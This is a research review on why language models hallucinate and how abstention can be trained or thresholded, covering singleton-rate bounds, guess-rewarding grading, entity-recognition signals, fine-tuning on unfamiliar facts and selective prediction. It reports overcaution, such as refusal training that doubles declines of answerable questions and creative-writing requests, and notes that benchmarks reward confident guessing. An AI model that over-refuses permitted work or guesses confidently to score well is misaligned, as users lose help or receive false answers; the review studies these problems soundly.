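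The classifier fails on birthdays because they follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This share estimates how much of the source the sample has missed, a standard statistical result due to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday examples are singletons, about 20% of new examples from the same source will involve birthdays that were not in the training data.

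The full bound also subtracts 2/364 for birthdays and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a sample of N examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the rate of false birthdays must therefore be at least 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that one can therefore estimate hallucination rates from simple counts of the training data, as long as the model is well enough calibrated.

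The model in this proof need not be overconfident in its token probabilities, unlike an image classifier that gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99. The model can spread probability evenly over all the dates and still produce a false sentence each time it outputs a date.

### Tests and limits of the argument

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models on facts about films. These models predict each item in a list from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Small transformers trained on invented biographies showed the same general relationship.

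They also tested the role of calibration by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, which made one model, T5-small, less well calibrated. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This fits the bound, which allows fewer false statements when δ is larger. However, late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while early repetition reduced their hallucinations by 8% to 10%. The theorem doesn't explain why the timing matters.

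These experiments support a general link between rare facts and hallucination, but don't confirm the exact size of the effect in large models. Miao and Kearns found that the size varied considerably with the model and the data. They also fine-tuned the transformers instead of pretraining them, and fine-tuning on new facts may have effects of its own.

*Innovation* (2026) identifies a conceptual limit in the 2024 version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala. That version has no separate notion of truth and counts a statement as a fact only if it could come from the training source. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version instead starts with a set of valid statements and a set of errors.

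The singleton bound also applies only to arbitrary facts. The number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" follows from a simple rule, and Kalai and colleagues attribute mistakes on that question to a poor model. They report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. The proof does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished system either. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" avoids all false statements by no longer matching the distribution of its training text.

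### Does grading reward guessing?

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Guessing is therefore always at least as good as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

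"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2). A guess with a 75% chance of being right then earns 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average, the same as abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

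The point about incentives is clearly correct, but the paper doesn't test how much they affect real models. Hallucination rates have fallen since tests such as AA-Omniscience began to penalise wrong answers, as the argument predicts, but many other aspects of training changed over the same period.

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all faced the same popular tests, but their models differ, which suggests that grading is only part of the explanation. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models did well because of low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied more on accuracy.

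Grading by accuracy alone also doesn't reward a model for overstating its confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a lucky guess improves a model's rank by the same amount whether the model states 10% or 98% confidence. This kind of grading can explain why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they state such high confidence.

### Internal signals for known and unknown names

Models can contain information about what they don't know, even when their answers don't show it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in Google's Gemma 2 models, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

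They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into a small number of directions, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Across all four subjects, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the directions for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the invented film "20 Angry Men".

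Ferrando and colleagues could change the answers by adjusting these signals. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smaller Gemma model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same change could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. When they strengthened the "known" direction, the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously refused.

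The signals seem to control how the model retrieves facts. Later layers normally retrieve facts by attending to the position of the name in the question. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced this attention, even for known names. But these changes to the signals were much larger than their natural variation. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises it as a default refusal that signals for known names suppress. This can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the AlexNet paper, which he did not write. The familiar name had partly suppressed the refusal, and the model produced a plausible title. When the researchers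 weakened the signals for known names, the model declined to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction that helped to predict wrong answers when the model did not refuse. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73.2%, which made it informative but far from reliable. When they asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still favoured "yes", although its internal activity distinguished known names from unknown ones.

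A model can correctly recognize a subject as familiar and still get a fact about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the smaller Gemma model, prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

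## What does teaching a language model new facts do to its confidence?

Fine-tuning a language model on new facts makes it get more questions wrong, including some it could answer before. The evidence that fine-tuning also makes the model more confident is much weaker, because few studies have measured confidence.

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. Suppose one example gives the birthplace of a violinist who hardly appears in the pretraining text. The model has no basis for the answer, but training still pushes it to name a town without hesitation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others suggested that many such examples teach the model a general habit of answering confidently, even when it doesn't know the answer.

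If this is right, the model should decline fewer of the questions it can't answer, or give its wrong answers higher probability. Most studies have instead measured accuracy on questions the model could already answer. A fall in that accuracy could come from forgetting as easily as from a habit of guessing.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

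- highly known (24% of facts): the most probable answer was always right;
- maybe known (23%): the most probable answer was sometimes right;
- weakly known (17%): the most probable answer was never right, but a random sample sometimes was;
- unknown (36%): every answer was wrong.

For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind but never placed Benedict in Hubbard County. The sorting seems sound, since even after fine-tuning the models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions.

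Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. They trained a model on each set for 50 passes through the data, by which point it reproduced every training answer. The test questions had no subjects or answers in common with the training examples, so the model had to rely on what it knew from pretraining.

### Slow learning, then a loss of accuracy

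The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. When training stopped there, removing the unknown examples from the training set barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes, the unknown examples clearly lowered accuracy, and the drop grew with their share of the training set.

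A simple formula fitted test accuracy, in percent, with an R² of 0.86:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the fraction of the training set that consists of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

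Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one group of facts at a time. The table gives test accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known questions | Maybe known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
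| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |

Long training on facts new to the model made it miss almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. The best training facts were those the model could already recall only some of the time, perhaps because they trained it to retrieve less certain knowledge.

Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. For instance, training on where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The largest drop on such questions was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the kinds in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to give answers that were not based on its knowledge. But they measured only accuracy, and they note that they did not separate forgetting from other causes.

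### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked more directly at what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A model that can't work out the answers to its unfamiliar training examples can still lower its loss by learning the single set of probabilities that does best across all those examples, regardless of the question. Kang and colleagues proposed that the model returns to this blind guess when it later gets unfamiliar questions. Image classifiers also tend to revert to a constant prediction, but theirs reflects the whole training set rather than just the unfamiliar examples.

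They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One training set spread the right answers evenly over the letters A to D. The other did so only for familiar examples, and its target answers for unfamiliar examples were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

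This experiment measured probabilities. The first result goes against the simple hypothesis, because fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions taught the model to be unsure. The second result shows how training can produce overconfidence. If the right answers in the test are spread evenly over the four letters, a model split between B and C is 50% confident but right only 25% of the time.

A model answering an open-ended question can be sure of the form of its answer but unsure of the content, as when it guesses a birthday. If every unfamiliar training example gives a definite answer, the model learns to assign almost no probability to "I don't know".

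How a model responds to unfamiliar questions depends on the answers it was trained to give to them. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. Training a model to say "I don't know" therefore helps only if those answers are paired with questions it can't answer.

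Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one version, the model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for either a wrong answer or abstaining, so it learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. In the other, it lost nothing for abstaining, so answering raised its expected score only when the chance of being right was above 60%, and it learned to abstain.

For long answers, Kang and colleagues trained models to write biographies and film and book plot summaries. A second model, the reward model, scored the facts in each text, but it could also make mistakes about unfamiliar subjects. If it scored false statements too highly, the writing model would learn to make things up. They therefore trained a cautious reward model on text generated by its own base model. That text was mostly wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give low scores to text about them.

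| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones. These experiments counted facts but did not measure confidence.

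### Teaching a model to decline

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same kind of relabelling on the training set that was half unknown. They reported accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, which gives these shares of all test questions:

| Target for unknown facts | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
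| "I don't know" | Best | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling cut wrong answers by more than half, and long training then did little further harm. But relabelling also reduced the number of right answers by about 7 in every 100 questions at the best stopping point.

*R-Tuning* (2023) is an earlier method of this kind. It has the model answer each training question and checks its answers. One version then replaces the target with a refusal wherever the model was wrong. The main version keeps the true answer and adds an expression of certainty or uncertainty. Models of 3 to 13 billion weights trained to refuse in this way declined a very high share of unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models rarely refused.

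Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it decline questions it could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two causes. The model can represent two questions in nearly the same way even though the training target is an answer for one and a refusal for the other. The model's knowledge also changes during training, so it may become able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know".

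A model's habit of declining to answer can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

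In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed unfamiliar claims from the training answers instead of relabelling whole questions. They split each answer into separate claims and asked the base model about each claim in five ways. They rewrote the answer without the claims that the model couldn't consistently recall, or turned it into a refusal if too little remained. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 3 4B with this method. The refusal rates are calculated from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

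| Type of question | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Ordinary questions, some with invented words swapped in | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The method roughly doubled refusals of answerable questions on all three sets. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since a small model won't know the answer to every answerable question. But the model also declined 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

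When Becker and colleagues asked for biographies of 500 people, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36% with the ordinary model to 56% with the new one. But the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and the new model declined 252 requests. Nearly all of these were for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up.

### A habit of guessing or damaged memories?

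Becker and colleagues also ran the test closest to the original hypothesis. They built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied how many of the factual claims in the other answers were known to the model. When all of the claims were known, the model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It declined 13 when half were known and 4 when none were. Unfamiliar claims in the training answers therefore almost eliminated refusals. The researchers did not control for answer length, which also differed somewhat between the sets, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

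The loss of accuracy on known facts may have another cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. They taught a 1.5-billion-weight model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes as names. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic but by at most 4 when they were codes. In a smaller test, names that mixed real fragments with code fragments caused intermediate losses.

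Kaplan and colleagues reason that if the model had simply learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done equal harm. The unequal harm is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but weaker evidence that the model didn't learn to guess. The model could learn to guess only on questions that resemble its training examples, and random codes look nothing like real places. Their test also used real places that the model had already learned well, so it can't show how the model treats places it hasn't learned.

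In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught models about invented people and measured how strongly the models attended to the person's name when answering. Training on unknown facts reduced this attention, and accuracy fell with it. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that later layers retrieve facts by attending to the name. A model that attends less to the name may produce an answer suited to the wording of the question instead of the person.

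The damage spread mainly to new tasks worded like the training task. Accuracy fell by 17% to 19% on these tasks and by 6% to 7% on tasks with different wording, whether or not the meaning was the same. Finishing the training with known facts, which made up 20% of the data, restored most of the lost accuracy. Dang and colleagues measured accuracy and attention, but not confidence.

### Larger models, low-rank fine-tuning and continued pretraining

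Larger models also lose accuracy, at least up to 32 billion weights. Dang and colleagues replaced one kind of known fact in the training set, such as birth years, with unknown facts of the same kind. On test questions of that kind, accuracy fell by about 54% of its original value in a model with 1.5 billion weights, 81% in one with 8 billion and 74% in one with 32 billion. These figures don't show whether size makes the problem worse, because the two larger models had a different training schedule. Kaplan and colleagues also found that two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended up about 11 points less accurate on well-known facts than after training on known facts alone.

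Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the loss but does not prevent it. The table gives results from Kaplan and colleagues' 1.5-billion-weight model, trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
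| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation penalizes a model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This preserved most of the old knowledge, and the model still learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Training only the attention layers preserved slightly more, but the model learned almost nothing new.

Continued pretraining, where the model keeps predicting text, can do similar damage. In Dang and colleagues' first setup, training on unknown birth years lowered accuracy on known ones from 66% to 56%. With ten times as much data, accuracy fell from 82% to 13%. They attribute the difference to the number of weight updates. Their training text was questions and answers joined together, so ordinary documents might have a different effect.

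### When researchers measure confidence

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) measured confidence and found nearly the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of known and unknown questions from the OBQA question-answering dataset. With known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps but confidence kept rising, so the model became overconfident. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Adding even a small share of known questions made calibration worse.

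A likely explanation is that cross-entropy training keeps raising the model's confidence on examples it already gets right, and it gets known facts right almost from the start. The model keeps making errors on unknown facts until it memorises them, and the loss penalises high confidence in those errors.

Memorisation could change the result. After 50 passes through the training data, Gekhman and colleagues' model reproduced every training answer it had not known before, so it had probably become very confident in those answers. They did not measure whether that confidence spread to other questions the model couldn't answer. One sign that it might, cited by Dang and colleagues, is a 2025 finding by Sun and others that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

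*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts from theory that models trained with cross-entropy, including by supervised fine-tuning, should be well calibrated, but makes no such prediction for reinforcement learning. The prediction could fail for a model that memorises a small training set, because low loss on the training examples would no longer imply low loss on new ones.

Stated confidence can also get worse after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Ordinary fine-tuning on one task worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, and the paper's own method worsened it by 9.1. The comparison did not separate training facts the models already knew from new ones, and lower accuracy can also worsen the Brier score, so the result doesn't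 show that new facts made the models more confident.

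## Can a system safely abstain by thresholding its confidence?

Abstaining below a confidence threshold works well when new inputs resemble the labelled examples used to choose the threshold. When unfamiliar inputs are mixed in, the same threshold can let through many confident mistakes, so the system needs a separate check of whether each input is familiar.

In selective prediction, a model produces an answer and a confidence score, and the system gives the answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 60 of those answers wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too.

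### The best threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so the system should answer above that level and abstain below it. If a wrong answer loses c points, the best threshold is c/(1 + c). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the general rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

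The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but the system has only its own confidence. If answers given with 0.95 confidence are right 95% of the time, they earn an average of 0.75 points each. If only 60% are right, they lose an average of 1 point each, while abstaining scores zero. Suppose the system answers every input with 0.95 confidence, and is right 95% of the time on familiar inputs but 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Once unfamiliar inputs make up more than 43% of the total, it does worse than a system that never answers.

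Underconfidence also loses points. If answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 90% of the time, the system abstains and gives up an average of 0.5 points on each.

### Ranking and scale

A confidence threshold works only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones within a population of inputs, and if a given score indicates the same chance of being right when the population changes. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

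A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but under the rewards above the system always abstains and earns nothing. If the model had the same accuracy but gave every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, the system could answer only the 70% of inputs it gets right and earn 0.7 points per input.

The next example has good ranking within each population but a scale that changes between them. All four groups are the same size.

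| Inputs | Confidence | Share right | Average reward for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 95% | +0.75 |
| Familiar | 0.7 | 85% | +0.25 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9 | 60% | −1.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.7 | 30% | −2.50 |

Accuracy rises with confidence in both populations. But a threshold of 0.8 accepts both the familiar and unfamiliar inputs with a confidence of 0.9, and answering them loses an average of 0.125 points per answer. A threshold below 0.7 does even worse, so this system does best by never answering. If it could tell which inputs were familiar, it would answer all of those and earn an average of 0.5 points per answer. Recalibrating the confidence scores with one formula for all inputs can't help, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same scores.

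### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

Kamath, Jia and Liang found this problem in BERT in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained the model on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia passages. They tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, which included news and trivia. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

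At a confidence of 0.6, the model answered about 80% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only about 45% of unfamiliar ones. If a correct answer earned 1 point and a mistake lost 4, answers at this confidence would average zero points on SQuAD and −1.75 on the unfamiliar questions. The model's average confidence was lower on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match its lower accuracy.

As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues added a second model, called a calibrator, that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It uses the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD questions and one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it with another. The table shows how many questions each method could answer at a given accuracy.

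| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax, after also training BERT on the extra dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average of 30 dropout passes | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Calibrator with dropout and the extra dataset | 60.0% | 35.0% |
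| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The extra dataset was more useful for training the calibrator than for training BERT. Averaging dropout passes did slightly better than the basic calibrator but takes 30 times as much computation per question. All the methods fell far short of a perfect ranking, especially at 90% accuracy.

The calibrator barely beat softmax when all the test questions were familiar or all were unfamiliar. Its advantage came from mixtures of the two, which suggests that the change of scale was the main problem it corrected. Without passage length as an input, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Typical passage lengths differ greatly between the datasets, so the calibrator may have used length partly as a crude check on familiarity. The calibrator helped most when the extra dataset resembled the unfamiliar test questions.

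These coverage figures use the best threshold for each test set, which can be found only by knowing the right answers. They measure how well each score ranks a mixture of questions, but they don't show that a threshold chosen in advance would keep accuracy at 80%.

Thresholds also did poorly on questions that have no answer. On a version of SQuAD that includes such questions, Kamath and colleagues treated low confidence as a sign that the passage contained no answer. This gave the right response 53.1% of the time with softmax and 54.0% with the calibrator, compared with 48.9% for a majority baseline. The unanswerable questions look much like answerable ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, whose confidence separated right answers from the rest but barely distinguished wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones.

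### Learning to predict the reward

Another approach is to include the penalty for mistakes in training. Kang and colleagues tested this in their work on image networks that revert to a constant prediction. They trained networks to predict the reward for choosing each class and for abstaining, using the same rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The system then took the action with the highest predicted reward.

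If such a network ignores its input, its best prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each of ten equally common classes and 0 for abstaining. A network that reverts to these predictions on unfamiliar images will therefore abstain.

On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Standard classifiers, which had no abstain option in training, almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting networks' advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Their rewards came fairly close to those of an ideal system that used a classifier with a confidence threshold and a temperature fitted on labelled examples of the unfamiliar images.

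The experiment shows that reversion to a constant can produce useful caution, but not that predicting rewards is better than thresholding confidence. The fairest comparison would have been with an ordinary classifier that abstains when its confidence is below 0.8, with a temperature fitted on familiar images, but the experiment didn't include one. In theory, both systems would start to abstain at the same point. As the probability p of being right falls from 1 to 0.8, the expected reward, 5p − 4, falls from 1 to 0, and each value has then moved 22% of the way to the constant it reverts to.

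Both also depend on how far the network reverts. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.80 confidence on images of house numbers, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably have accepted many of them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say when reversion is reliable, and that other methods are probably better at selective prediction.

### Do language models know when to abstain?

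Most language models have no explicit threshold, so the model's own output determines whether it answers or abstains. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises or no known answer, while others lacked essential information. For example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog whose dose is prescribed in milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A response that asks for the weight counts as abstaining.

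The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This share ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion weights made almost no difference on average. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

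Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training emphasised. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length made its answers more accurate but did not improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary refusals.

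Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers teaches models to be too definite. This resembles the argument that grading rewards guessing, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar weakness across six families of reasoning models, and that changing the training reward can reduce it.

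The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, and newer ones vary widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They replaced the right answer with a wrong one and asked again. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

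This small change doesn't necessarily mean that the models are bad at estimating whether they can answer correctly. Removing the right option should matter mainly when a model could have recognised it, because otherwise abstaining is equally appropriate in both versions. The results do show that a model can abstain often without responding much to whether a right answer is available, so a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model abstains when it should.

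An earlier model, GPT-4o, had a similar problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how often models abstained on questions they had previously answered correctly and incorrectly. On the factual test SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 17% of the questions it had got wrong and 14% of those it had got right.

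### Putting the threshold in the prompt or outside the model

A model may not follow a confidence threshold stated in its prompt. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, prompting each version to abstain if its chance of being right was below a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

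Adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point. The models responded to the wording rather than the number. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the threshold had little effect on whether the models gave that answer. Moon did not test leading commercial models, which may follow such instructions better.

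The prompt wording that works also differs between models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions with a prompt written for GPT-4o until the stated threshold reached 80%. It abstained much more often with other wordings.

Software outside the model can apply a confidence threshold exactly, but it still needs a good confidence score. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on questions about images and documents. Treating the lowest rating as abstention caught only 14 of 253 unanswerable questions on one test, because the model rarely gave that rating.

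Moon used a different score, the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. After recalibration on labelled questions from the same test, an external threshold gave these average results:

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

Coverage fell as the threshold rose, as expected, but thresholding didn't always help on new questions. When Moon recalibrated the score on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set of questions about both popular and obscure subjects, a threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of answers, and the system scored worse than if it had always abstained. In the other direction, the threshold made the system abstain too often but was still useful. So whether a transferred threshold does harm can depend on the direction of the shift.

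### What guarantees require

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that can guarantee an error rate without assuming the model is good. The standard version outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It starts with labelled calibration examples the model hasn't trained on, and gives each one an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right label. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

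If the new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the others. So it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the set contains the right label. This assumes only that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and unfamiliar inputs break that assumption.

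The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of the inputs are familiar and their sets contain the right label 98% of the time. A 90% guarantee still holds if the sets for the other 10% contain it only 18% of the time, because the overall rate is 90%. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee the chosen rate exactly for every kind of input without assumptions about the data. Weighting the calibration examples can help too, with the same limits as in recalibration.

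Even if 90% of a system's prediction sets contain the right label, fewer than 90% of its answers may be right. Suppose the system answers only when its set contains a single label, which happens on 500 of 1,000 inputs. If 100 sets miss the right label and all of them are single-label sets, only 80% of its answers are right. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aims to control the error rate among the answers a system gives.

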